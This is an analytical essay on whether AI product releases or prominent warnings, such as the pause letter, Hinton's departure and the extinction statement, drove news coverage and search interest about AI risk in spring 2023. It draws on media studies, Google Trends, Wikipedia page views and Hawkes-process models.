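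| Kind of burst | Rise before the peak | Share of views on the peak day | Typical *p* | Day 10 compared with day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing | Very little | 80% or more | 1.4 | 4% |
| Outside shock, much sharing | Very little | 20% to 80% | 0.6 | 25% |
| Word-of-mouth growth | Substantial | 20% or less | 0.2 | 63% |

A Hawkes process predicts all three values of *p* from a single number describing how long people wait before acting on what they hear. The fit is impressive, but sorting the videos by peak-day share partly guarantees the order of the results, because a burst that fades quickly has most of its views on the peak day. The rise before the peak is a more independent test, and when Crane and Sornette grouped videos by how fast their views faded, the slowest group did have much more build-up.

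Mitchell and Cates tested the claims by simulation in *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions* (2009). They simulated bursts caused by outside shocks, some with little sharing and some with much, and could tell the two kinds apart every time by the peak-day share. But the values of *p* for real YouTube videos varied far more than the model could explain. Mitchell and Cates suggested averaging many bursts of the same kind for a better estimate. The four events considered here are each unique and can't be averaged this way, so a single decay rate from 2023 is weak evidence of how much sharing took place.

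The start of a spike doesn't help much in identifying its cause for these four events either, because each became public on a particular day. New events also interrupted some of the declines. *Expecting to be HIP* (2016) argued that most online items face a continuing mixture of outside stimuli and echoes, as AI risk surely did in May 2023.

Fitting a Hawkes process directly to the dates of articles may not show what caused a spike. Sornette (2026) showed in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* that more outside input and stronger echoes can produce exactly the same rise in total mentions. Only the delays between mentions can distinguish the two, since only echoes follow earlier mentions in a characteristic pattern.

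Sornette's method rarely misclassified a surge as runaway echoes in simulations where outside input rose five-fold and the branching ratio stayed at 0.65. But false alarms rose from 4% to 34% when the assumption about how long echoes last was wrong. Daily totals would make the problem harder because they hide echoes that arrive within hours.

The usual error is to find too much echoing. Researchers who assume that outside input is steady when it is changing will count those changes as echoes. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) demonstrated this with financial trading, where two ways of modelling the outside input gave branching ratios of 0.89 and 0.54 for the same data. One outside event would become about nine events in total at the higher ratio and about two at the lower. Steady outside input is a poor assumption for spring 2023, which had several product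 launches and two White House and Senate occasions. *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors* (2020) offers a method that lets outside input vary, but only slowly, so it does not suit a sudden change such as a launch day.

### What timing cannot settle

Interrupted time series analysis works best when an effect is quick or comes after a known delay. Lopez Bernal and colleagues chose to study heart attacks and similar emergencies for this reason, and noted that lung cancer would have been less suitable. GPT-4 could have had a delayed effect on attention, as subscribers tried it and told their friends. If that took two weeks, the effect would have appeared at the same time as the pause letter.

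Allowing for delays creates a different problem, because a researcher who can choose any delay can attribute any rise to an earlier event. Even if the delay is limited to 33 days, at least one of the four events could account for a rise beginning on any day from 14 March to 2 July.

People sometimes react to an event before it happens. For example, the Harry Potter film's release date was public, so advertising could have produced some of the build-up that Crane and Sornette attributed to word of mouth. Early reactions also raise the baseline, which makes the event's effect look too small. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026) pointed out in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys* that few events are either fully expected or fully unexpected. The pause letter surprised most readers, but its early signatories and any journalists who had it under embargo knew it was coming.

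*Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2019) distinguishes collateral events, which are reactions to the event under study, from simultaneous events, which merely happen at about the same time. The White House meeting, three days after Hinton's departure, was probably a simultaneous event, since that is little time to bring together a vice president and four chief executives. The pause letter is harder to classify, because GPT-4 may have prompted it.

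Organisers can also time a warning for greater effect, as those behind the pause letter may have done. Muñoz and colleagues gave the example of a partisan news outlet that holds back a scandal until it will do the most damage.

Choosing search terms after seeing the results can bias the comparison between releases and warnings. Searches for "GPT-4" will almost certainly show a jump on 14 March, and searches for "Geoffrey Hinton" one on 1 May, but neither jump would show whether releases or warnings did more to draw attention to AI risk. Broader terms also leave room for choice, because "AI risk", "AI danger" and "AI extinction" may peak on different days even if the search data are accurate.

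If a researcher tries 20 unrelated terms, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect where none exists, the chance of at least one false result is 64%. The true error rate may well be higher than 5%. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* (Frese, 2026) tested this for opinion surveys by running more than 45 million placebo tests. Standard methods found false effects more than twice as often as they should have, partly because opinions were already changing and partly because different kinds of people answered early and late. At an error rate of 10%, the chance of at least one false result among the 20 terms rises to 88%.

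The best protection against mistaking coincidence for cause is to choose the search terms, dates and time window before looking at the data, then run the same test on days without a major model release or warning. If attention jumped as much on 20 April as on 1 May, Hinton's warning probably did not cause the 1 May jump.

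## News coverage: how much was written, and how much of it was about danger

News coverage of AI was already growing quickly before OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March and before the pause letter came out. Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, collected headlines about AI and ChatGPT from 100 popular English-language news sources, most of them American or European. The monthly total more than tripled, from 748 in December 2022 to 2,716 in February 2023.

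Coverage began to grow later than ChatGPT's popularity did. Karanouh's collection begins on 23 November, a week before ChatGPT's launch, and has 173 headlines from the last eight days of that month, or about 22 a day. The average rose only to 24 a day in December, although ChatGPT reached a million users within days of its launch. In February it was 97 a day.

The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found a similar delay. Its counts, published in the Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, draw on Media Cloud, a database of online news, and on an archive of television broadcasts. Online coverage of ChatGPT rose sharply only in January and February, around the time Google announced Bard and Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing. Television channels began airing stories about chatbots almost every day in the same period.

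Newsrooms may have needed time to notice how many people were using ChatGPT, and may have found a contest between Google and Microsoft easier to write about than a free research preview. A count of headlines from only the week after 30 November would have made the most important capability release of the period look minor. A famous scientist's resignation, by contrast, is news the same day. Comparing the first three days after GPT-4's release with the first three after Hinton's announcement may therefore understate the effect of the release.

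The monthly totals don't show clearly how much GPT-4 added to coverage. Headlines roughly doubled each month from December to February. At that rate, there would have been about 4,800 in March by the 29th, when Karanouh's collection ends, even without a new model. Subtracting the earlier months from the collection's total gives either about 2,900 headlines for March, well below that trend, or about 5,800, well above it. The figure depends on whether the monthly counts include the duplicates and irrelevant items that Karanouh later removed.

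Most of these headlines were probably about companies and products. After the search terms, the most frequent words included Google, Microsoft, stock, launch and market. No word for risk, danger or warning was in Karanouh's top thirty. The thirtieth word appeared 169 times in 7,989 headlines, so any single danger word appeared in at most about 2% of them.

The Tow Center's television data also point towards new products, since business channels, especially CNBC, gave ChatGPT more airtime than the cable news channels did. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, complained to CJR that coverage was "led by what the companies say this technology is going to do". New products therefore explain the growth in coverage up to mid-March much better than warnings do.

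### A surge in May with two possible causes

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) tracks weekly coverage by topic, using 24,827 English-language articles that 703 news outlets published between January 2018 and November 2023. Software grouped articles with similar wording into 100 clusters, and the researchers assigned each cluster to one of ten topics. The two largest topics were corporate technology, with 19% of the articles, and regulation and security, with 16%.

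Articles on corporate technology spiked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February, which Xian and colleagues linked to the announcements of Bard and the new Bing. Articles on regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May. They suggested the White House meeting with AI executives on 4 May as an explanation for that surge.

Hinton's departure from Google, announced on 1 May, is an obvious rival explanation, and the timing does not favour the meeting over it. The three dates are all Sundays, and each could mark either the first or the last day of a week. If the week ended on 7 May, it included both Hinton's announcement and the meeting. If it began on 7 May, both had happened a few days earlier. The February dates slightly favour reading the dates as the ends of weeks, because that places Bard and Bing inside the first peak week.

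The topic labels slightly favour the meeting as the explanation for the surge. Typical words in one regulation cluster were "congress", "agency" and "government", which fit a story about the vice president and four chief executives. A story about a scientist leaving Google could easily have ended up in a corporate cluster. But the regulation and security topic also covered phishing attacks and the European Union's AI legislation, so some of the surge may have been unrelated to either event.

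The choice of articles probably also led the study to undercount coverage of Hinton. Xian and colleagues kept only articles that named a well-known model together with its company, because some model names, such as Google's PaLM, are also ordinary words. A report that Hinton had left Google and feared for humanity would not qualify unless it also mentioned, say, ChatGPT and OpenAI. Reports of the White House meeting would have qualified more easily, because the head of OpenAI attended and journalists often introduced OpenAI as the maker of ChatGPT.

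The study therefore probably undercounts warnings about AI in general. The title of its peer-reviewed version, *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, describes the sample more precisely.

Both events probably contributed to the surge. Hinton's warning came first and may have made editors more willing to treat the meeting as a story about danger. Regulation stories surged after prominent people spoke, while corporate stories had surged after product announcements. This is weak evidence that warnings drove one kind of coverage and releases drove the other, because the pattern partly reflects how articles are categorized. An article about a new chatbot counts as corporate technology even if chatbots also make people more interested in regulation.

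The sample also leans towards product news. It includes 1,921 items from PR Newswire and 1,155 from Business Wire, which both distribute company press releases, but only 128 articles from The New York Times. Xian and colleagues' software rated 66% of all articles neutral in tone and 28% positive. The negative share would probably be higher without the press releases, since companies seldom discuss the dangers of their own products in them. Articles on regulation and security were noticeably less positive, with a tone between neutral and negative.

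Topics also varied by country. Regulation and security made up 35% of the Canadian articles and 31% of the British ones, while the largest topic in India was corporate technology, at 38%. A strong reaction to a warning in one country could therefore be hard to see in a worldwide total.

### More danger per article, or more articles?

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, examined how often journalists connected AI with danger. They gathered 5,846 articles from the six months before and six months after ChatGPT's launch, drawn from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India.

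Software then labelled each phrase in the sentences about AI by the kind of situation it described. The verb "to warn", for example, signals a *warning*. The researchers compared how common the danger-related labels were before and after the launch. They also took 200 sentences with danger language from each period, and two people independently judged whether AI was the source of the danger in each one.

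| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, monthly average | 132 | 842 |
| Mentions of AI per article | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Articles with at least one danger phrase | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger phrases as a share of all labelled phrases | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source (first and second coder) | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI (first and second coder) | 13% and 16% | 28% and 30.5% |

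The study's abstract reports a tenfold increase in media attention, but the monthly averages show an increase of a little over sixfold, and even that may be too high. The researchers found the articles through Google searches for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning", and the search for "ChatGPT" could have found almost nothing from before its launch. They also noted signs that Google favours recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, which could mean that Fox had ignored AI or that the search missed its older stories.

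Warnings rose to as much as three times their earlier share of all labelled phrases. The share of phrases about risky situations nearly doubled, while phrases about general problems became less common. The change in the two coders' judgements is also large. With 200 sentences from each period, the sampling error on the first coder's 29-point increase is only about nine points either way.

Among sentences that contained danger language, the share that presented AI as the threat rose from about a third before ChatGPT to about two thirds afterwards. Many of the earlier sentences gave AI a neutral or helpful role, such as detecting a threat. More than half of the articles contained no danger phrase about AI, so the two-thirds figure does not describe AI coverage as a whole.

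The share of articles with a danger phrase rose more modestly, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of this rise may be because articles mentioned AI about a third more often than before, so each one had more chances to include such a phrase.

Roughly four fifths of the growth in danger coverage came from there being more articles about AI, and one fifth from a larger share of them mentioning danger. Before ChatGPT, about 50 of 132 articles a month (37.7%) contained some danger language about AI. Afterwards, about 377 of 842 did (44.8%). If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317.

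For an availability cascade, the total number of articles probably matters more than the share about danger. A regular reader of these sites could have seen stories about AI danger seven or eight times as often as before, even if editors' attitudes to AI had barely changed. Since the growth in volume began with ChatGPT and its rivals, new products also contributed indirectly to the danger stories.

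The source of the extra danger language is harder to identify, because Ryazanov and colleagues divided their data only at ChatGPT's launch. The period after the launch includes Bing, GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure, and the researchers did not try to separate the effects of these events. The data end on 31 May, one day after the extinction statement, which is too early to show the statement's effect.

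The kinds of danger reported suggest that both the new models and the prominent warnings contributed to the increase. Part of it came from specific misuses of the new systems, such as fraud and cheating in exams, which journalists could find without a famous scientist's help. Another part came from broad or unspecified threats, which are closer to the language of the pause letter and Hinton's interviews. These broader threats made up about half of the increase by one coder's judgement and two fifths by the other's, so neither the models nor the warnings clearly mattered more.

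The tripling of warning language is weaker evidence for the influence of prominent people than it first appears, because a headline saying that Hinton warns about AI itself counts as warning language. Phrases that report statements and phrases about leaders also became more common, so journalists were quoting experts and executives more often. In 18% of the warnings, AI was part of the speaker's description, as in "an AI pioneer warns". The increase shows that newspapers reported the many warnings made that season, but it doesn't show that those warnings made journalists more worried in their other articles.

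New systems may also have prompted many of the warnings. CJR's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023), published a week after the extinction statement, attributed the growing number of dire warnings in large part to the rapid development of tools such as ChatGPT. This is the impression of two media journalists, not a measurement, but they were following the coverage as it happened.

### Extinction as a share of the danger

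The pause letter included the question of whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and the extinction statement was only about the risk of extinction. Fraud and exam cheating are very different dangers, so testing whether these warnings changed the subject of the news requires counting stories about existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future.

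For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both "existential risk" and AI. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005. Only about 200 came from British newspapers, or about one a month since the first in 2007. The worldwide number began to rise noticeably around 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT.

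Well-known people had been giving similar warnings throughout that time. In the mid-2010s Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and Stephen Hawking said it could end the human race. Few scientists have been as famous as Hawking, yet the British total stayed small. This is some of the better evidence that a prominent name is not enough to produce heavy coverage, and that editors became more interested in 2023 because capable systems were available to the public.

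The comparison is rough, however, because Nerlich's search would miss an article that quoted Hawking on the end of humanity but never used the words "existential risk". The warnings of 2023 also came from people who had built the technology, which gave them a different kind of authority.

Swedish commentators had ample opportunity to write about AI risk. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute and one of the main people behind the pause letter, is Swedish, and the national media sometimes consult him as an expert. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023, a period that includes all four of the spring's events. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, read them all and kept the 74 that were really about it.

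Only 11 of the 74 opinion pieces argued mainly about long-term risk, a category that covered hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence. Another 31 dealt with short-term risks such as biased facial recognition, and 32 made no argument about risk. The number of opinion pieces grew considerably from January 2023. Pieces about short-term risk increased the most, while those about long-term risk increased only modestly.

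The few Swedish pieces on long-term risk came from a narrow group. Academics wrote eight of the 11, someone from industry wrote one, and academics and people from industry wrote two together. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four. No computer scientist, politician or campaign group contributed any. One piece, which accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared on 18 February 2023, before GPT-4 and the spring's prominent warnings.

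If the letter and the statement had set off an informational or reputational cascade among Swedish commentators, a wider range of authors would probably have taken up the theme by October. But with only 11 pieces, a handful more would change the result. Opinion pages also depend on which submissions editors accept, and news reports in the same papers may have given existential risk more space.

A much larger sample also suggests that existential risk is a small part of the coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 articles about AI from news outlets in 27 countries, dated from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the 16,312 articles that reported harms or risks and then to sort the harms by type. An article could have more than one type.

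| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore featured in about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of all the AI articles the researchers collected. The share was somewhat higher in Europe (9.0%) and in right-leaning outlets (9.1%). The model's labels are imperfect, and the researchers reported only types for which it caught at least 70% of the examples people identified. Even so, an error large enough to make existential risk a leading subject seems unlikely.

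The share of coverage about danger depends heavily on how danger is defined. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham and colleagues classified 12,385 articles from six countries differently, and found safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems in 20% of the American ones. That category includes both chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break and machines that might wipe out humanity. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about weak safeguards, and right-leaning ones about extinction. The 20% and the 7.2% could therefore be quoted to support opposite claims about whether AI danger was a major theme.

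In 2023, two years before he helped measure how seldom existential risk came up, Diakopoulos complained to CJR about the "Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". His complaint and the low shares could both be right, because a count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page, and the warnings were covered very prominently. *AISN #28*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter reviewing the organization's year, says the extinction statement made the front page of The New York Times and lists ten other major outlets that covered it.

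An average over nearly three years can also hide a short burst. If existential risk had reached 25% of risk coverage in the first week of June 2023 and then dropped back, the overall figure would hardly have changed.

### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published a daily or weekly count of stories about extinction or existential risk that directly compares the four events. Existing studies either cover the right dates without counting these stories separately, or count them separately but over periods too long to tell the events apart.

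| Source | What it counts | Period | Finest division of time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karanouh | Headlines on AI or ChatGPT | 23 November 2022 to 29 March 2023 | Months |
| Xian and colleagues | Articles naming a language model and its company | January 2018 to November 2023 | Weeks, by broad topic |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Danger language in articles on AI | 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 | Before and after ChatGPT |
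| Nerlich | Articles with "existential risk" and AI | 2005 to 8 June 2023 | A long-run timeline |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish opinion pieces on AI, by type of risk | 2000 to 25 October 2023 | A running total |
| Allaham and colleagues | Articles on AI harms, by type | January 2022 to October 2024 | The whole period |

The organisers' own figures do not show how much coverage the warnings received. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 1,300 articles mentioning the institute "in the past six months" but does not give the dates. Its examples of media work include pieces from September 2023 and later, so the period may not include the spring. Some of the articles are probably about nuclear and autonomous weapons, on which the institute also campaigns. The Center for AI Safety's list of outlets shows how widely the extinction statement was reported,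 but not how many stories it produced or how long the coverage lasted.

Dividing the number of stories about extinction each day by the number of stories about AI would avoid crediting an event with growth in coverage that was already under way. The dates when that share rose would help show whether GPT-4 or the warnings changed what AI stories were about as well as how many there were.

The same count should include the second half of April, the quiet stretch before Hinton's announcement. None of these sources gives a separate figure for stories about existential risk in those two weeks. Without that figure, news coverage cannot show whether alarm about extinction lasted between events or started again with each one.

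## Search interest: curiosity about products and searches about danger

Search figures are a closer measure of what the public wanted to know than counts of news stories, which reflect what editors chose to publish. Google Trends, a free tool, provides search figures for any day in spring 2023.

### What Google Trends measures

Google Trends does not report how many people searched for something. Google takes a sample of searches, works out what share of them included a term on each date, and rescales the shares so that the highest one in the chart is 100:

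score = 100 × share on that date / highest share in the chart

In a made-up example, "ChatGPT" accounts for 4,000 of every million searches on its busiest day, and "AI extinction" accounts for 2 of every million on its own busiest day. Someone who downloads data for the two terms separately will see each peak at 100, and might conclude that the public was equally interested in both. If they download the terms together, "ChatGPT" still peaks at 100 but "AI extinction" peaks at 0.05, too low to show up on the chart.

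In late May 2023, Today in the Markets' *Bitcoin did it better* reported that searches for "AI" had reached an all-time high, with a score of 89. A term charted alone would score 100 at its all-time high, so the chart probably also included "Bitcoin", which had a higher peak in 2017.

Sampling makes the scores noisy, especially for rare phrases, where a few extra searches in the sample can double the score. Each score is a share of all searches, so it can fall just because people search more for something else, such as King Charles' coronation on 6 May.

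Searches for product and general terms, such as "ChatGPT", "GPT-4" and "AI", mostly reflect curiosity or an attempt to reach a website. Searches for risk terms, such as "AI risk", "AI extinction" and "is AI dangerous", are closer to the subject of the warnings, although people looking up "AI risk management" for work also raise the score for "AI risk". Neither kind of search shows how worried the searcher is.

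The most informative result would be a new model increasing searches about danger or a warning increasing searches about products, for example if GPT-4 led people to search for the dangers of AI or Hinton's warning led them to look up ChatGPT.

### The level in February 2023

Three weeks before GPT-4's release, Stewart (2023) measured search interest in AI for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *How popular is ChatGPT?* compares searches for AI terms with searches for familiar ones. Since its launch, "ChatGPT" had drawn more US searches than Taylor Swift, but only about a third as many as the word game Wordle. Interest in Wordle had fallen to about a third of its spring 2022 level, so ChatGPT had roughly a ninth of the search interest Wordle had then.

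US searches for OpenAI had risen about 15-fold since ChatGPT's announcement. Worldwide searches about AI had roughly tripled in less than a year, from about the number for dinosaurs to about the number for birds.

ChatGPT's launch, the biggest capability release of the period, transformed searches for products, but Stewart could not tell by eye whether it had affected searches about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alignment searches had quadrupled in two years but were still only about as common as searches about colonising the moon. However, "alignment" is a specialist term, and a newly worried person would be more likely to type "is AI dangerous".

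### Interest in ChatGPT from March to June

Few Trends figures have been published for the following four months, apart from the May record for "AI". That record came more than two months after GPT-4's release, with a Senate hearing and Hinton's departure in between, so it fits either explanation.

Wikipedia page views are a useful second measure because they are actual counts. The Signpost (2023), a newspaper about Wikipedia written by its volunteers, lists each week's ten most viewed English articles. "ChatGPT" was on the list for most of the spring. It was the most viewed English article of the year, with 49.5 million views, according to Axios' *ChatGPT was Wikipedia's most viewed article of 2023* (2023).

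The table covers 19 February to 24 June, except the week of 21 May. In the two weeks marked "under", the article was not in the top ten, so the figure is an upper limit based on the tenth-placed article's views.

| Week | Views of "ChatGPT" | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 19–25 February | 1,123,325 | |
| 26 February–4 March | 1,156,469 | |
| 5–11 March | 1,314,137 | |
| 12–18 March | under 1,486,094 | GPT-4 |
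| 19–25 March | 1,774,068 | |
| 26 March–1 April | 2,102,375 | Reports of the pause letter |
| 2–8 April | 1,957,207 | |
| 9–15 April | 1,699,710 | |
| 16–22 April | 1,720,995 | |
| 23–29 April | 2,150,517 | |
| 30 April–6 May | 1,683,770 | Hinton's departure; White House meeting |
| 7–13 May | 1,759,107 | |
| 14–20 May | 1,575,194 | Senate hearing |
| 28 May–3 June | 1,354,094 | Extinction statement |
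| 4–10 June | 1,635,172 | |
| 11–17 June | 1,777,074 | |
| 18–24 June | under 1,377,230 | |

GPT-4's launch had surprisingly little immediate effect. Views of the "ChatGPT" article rose by at most 13% in launch week, and the separate article on GPT-4 did not make the top ten. Views of "ChatGPT" had already been climbing, and in the week before the launch *Who died?* (Igordebraga, Max BuddyRoo and TheJoebro64, 2023) mentioned a *South Park* episode about the chatbot.

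A week later, views of "ChatGPT" were 35% higher than in the week before the launch, and the article ranked first. GPT-4 may have taken a few days to reach the general public, but *Long live machine, the future supreme* (Igordebraga, TheJoebro64 and colleagues, 2023) also pointed to other product news, including new chatbots from Google and the Chinese company Baidu, and a bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations.

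People who already followed AI reacted faster. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) collected English-language posts up to 26 March and removed irrelevant ones and those from likely bots. This left 245,174 posts about GPT-4 from its first 13 days, or about 18,900 a day, compared with an average of about 15,000 a day for ChatGPT since its launch. The collection ends three days before reports of the pause letter, so it cannot show whether the letter drew as many posts.

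Much of this online attention had little to do with danger. Posts about AI tools were generally positive. Among posts about AI more broadly, the topic that grew most after ChatGPT's release was related to cryptocurrency.

The pause letter coincided with a 19% rise in views of "ChatGPT", to 2.1 million. Views then fell for two weeks, to slightly below their level before the letter. In the last full week of April they rose 25%, to the highest figure in the table, although none of the four events took place that week. Igordebraga, TheJoeBro64 and colleagues (2023), in *Coronation, chatbot, celebs*, offered no explanation beyond people's continued interest in AI. Because views could rise this much with no obvious cause, the smaller rise at the time of the letter is weak evidence that the letter had an effect.

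In the week of Hinton's announcement, views fell by 22%. They fell from an unusually high figure, so the decline could hide a small increase on 1 May. But there is no sign that his warning led large numbers of people to read about ChatGPT. Igordebraga and colleagues connected that week's interest with the Hollywood writers' strike, in which AI-written scripts were an issue, and did not mention Hinton.

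In the week of the extinction statement, the article had 1.35 million views (Igordebraga, Spinixster and colleagues, 2023, *Are you afraid of spiders?*), only 3% more than in the week before GPT-4's release. Views then rose for two weeks, but such a slow response to the statement would be unusual. *GoogleTrendArchive* (Urman, Hannák and Baumann, 2026) collected more than 7.6 million surges in Google searches from late 2024 onwards, and their median duration was 3.3 hours.

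The weekly figures show the background level of interest better than they show the effect of individual events. The ChatGPT article averaged about 1.94 million views a week in the second half of April, after an ordinary burst of attention to the pause letter would have ended, up from 1.20 million in the three weeks before GPT-4's launch week. Interest in ChatGPT had not fallen back, contrary to what the separate-shocks account would predict. Igordebraga, TheJoebro64 and SSSB (2023), in *Top 25 Report*, compared the article's run of first places that month to Facebook's a decade earlier.

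The most natural explanation is that more people were using ChatGPT. Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, put visits to the site at 266 million in December and 1.76 billion in April. But its figures show growth slowing, with no GPT-4 boom. Average daily visits grew by about 80% in February, 41% in March and 16% in April. Fortune reported that unique visitors fell by 5.7% in June. Restricting GPT-4 to paying subscribers probably limited its effect on visits.

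The two prominent warnings in May therefore seem to have done little to increase curiosity about ChatGPT, the best-known product. The public may still have paid attention to the warnings, since someone alarmed by Hinton had no particular reason to look up ChatGPT.

### Searches about danger

Daily search scores for risk terms around each event would be the most relevant figures, but they seem never to have been published. Without them, nobody can yet give the date, height or rate of decay of a peak in searches for "AI extinction" or "is AI dangerous" for any of the four events. The gap is odd, because anyone can still download the scores from Google Trends. It would take an afternoon to chart a few risk terms alongside a steady reference term, as Stewart did using "Taylor Swift" as the reference.

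Google's Trending Now page also shows which searches are surging, regardless of which terms a researcher would choose. It would have been ideal for this question, but Google keeps only the last seven days of data. Urman and colleagues began archiving the page on 28 November 2024, about eighteen months too late to help here.

Wikipedia's weekly top-ten lists set only loose upper limits on interest in the warnings. Hinton's article did not make the list in the week of his announcement, when the tenth-place article had 928,040 views. In the week of the extinction statement, the tenth-place article had 587,101, so the article on existential risk from AI presumably had fewer. (The compilers sometimes leave out articles with suspicious traffic, but neither of these is an obvious candidate.) Views of Hinton's article could have risen sharply for a day without putting it on the list. The lists show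 only that ChatGPT's article had at least 1.8 times as many views as Hinton's in the week of his announcement.

Even a clear peak in searches for a risk term can be hard to explain. On 5 June 2025, the Google Trends scores for "AI risk" and "AI safety" both rose sharply. They stayed high until 2 August, then dropped straight back to their earlier trend of steady growth.

A European Commission consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems has been suggested as a cause, but it does not fit the timing well. It opened on 6 June, the day after the rise began, and lasted about six weeks, so it would have ended roughly a fortnight before the drop. It was also aimed at specialists. The searches stopped almost overnight, whereas public interest usually fades gradually. Automated searches or a change in Google's processing would fit that pattern better, though there is no direct evidence for either.

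If the same rise had started on 1 May 2023, it would have looked like excellent evidence that Hinton had alarmed the public. A researcher could have tested that explanation by looking at the shape of the rise and at whether searches for related phrases, such as "is AI dangerous", rose at the same time.

### A model of patents and monthly searches

In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) used monthly US data from January 2014 to December 2023 to study whether AI innovation drives public interest or the reverse. They measured innovation by counting AI patent documents in eight fields, such as speech, computer vision and hardware, and public interest by Google Trends scores for 20 search terms. The terms included "machine learning", "deepfake", "AI regulation" and "ChatGPT", but none was about extinction.

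The researchers had downloaded the data for each search term separately, so they first rescaled each series against its own history. They then combined the series into one index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mixture of several series that captures the most variation. This mixture captured 59% of the variation. A second mixture, which they did not use in the main model, reflected the later surge in searches about generative AI and its governance, so the main index may miss much of what was distinctive about 2023.

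Their model combines a Hawkes process for patents with a monthly model of searches, and links between the two can run in either direction. They chose its settings using data up to 2022 and tested its forecasts on data from 2023.

The version Rafe and Das selected has links from patents to searches but not the reverse. Adding the reverse links made its patent forecasts worse, which is some evidence against public interest driving patents. The evidence that patents drive public interest is much weaker. When they removed the links from patents to searches, the error in the search forecasts stayed at 0.295, the same as for a simpler standard model.

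Another part of the model uses recent patent counts to forecast searches directly. Leaving them out raised the error by 0.020, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.033 to 0.052, so the counts may not have helped.

The links also look more stable than they are. Four of the eight possible links from patents to searches were active in every run, but Rafe and Das had capped the number at half. They had also switched off the reverse links in the selected version, so it could hardly have found any. Three of the four active links were the same in all five runs with different random starting points, which is more meaningful.

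They also tested whether four milestones of 2022 changed the relationship between patents and searches. For each month of that year, they compared one model fitted to the surrounding two years with separate models for the periods before and after. The eight months without a milestone served as placebos. February, a placebo, ranked first, and November, when ChatGPT launched, ranked 11th of 12.

ChatGPT may still have changed public interest despite this result. OpenAI launched it on the last day of November, so its first full month, December, counted as a placebo. The ranking also combined patents with searches, and patent offices had no reason to publish differently after the launch. On the search score alone, December came second and November fifth.

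Patents are a poor stand-in for capability releases. A patent application typically becomes public about 18 months after filing, and few people ever read one, whereas people could try ChatGPT for themselves at home.

Even if the model used launch dates instead of patents, monthly search data would be too coarse to separate the events of 2023. The model may help explain the slow growth of interest over a decade, but it can't show which of two events two weeks apart drew the public's attention.

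### When a release needs a second event

The slow response to GPT-4 on Wikipedia has a later parallel. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that it reported was competitive with the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Mainstream attention peaked a week later, on 27 January. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value that day.

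*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) counted posts mentioning DeepSeek from 17 groups of users on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. After the release on 20 January, mentions rose slightly in the groups closest to AI, such as AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers. Mentions in the other groups stayed largely flat until the 27th.

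An event window covering the three days after R1's release would have missed most of the public response, because most people noticed the release only when its consequences became news. An analyst using a window centred on 27 January would have attributed the whole response to an app ranking and a fall in share prices, neither of which would have happened without the release.

Huynh and colleagues also tried to separate people's direct reactions to the news from posts prompted by the accounts they followed. In ten of the eleven groups with reliable estimates, each newly engaged user prompted more than one other user to engage at the peak, enough for engagement to grow within the network for a time. These estimates are probably too high because the model allows for a surge of outside news only on 27 January, so it attributes any extra posts prompted by the next day's newspapers to the network.

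The pause letter could have drawn attention to GPT-4 in spring 2023, as the market fall did to R1. But most Americans had never heard of the company that made R1, while GPT-4 was the successor to a famous product. In the same Bluesky data, mentions of ChatGPT had their largest spike when a later successor, GPT-5, launched, without a second event to prompt it.

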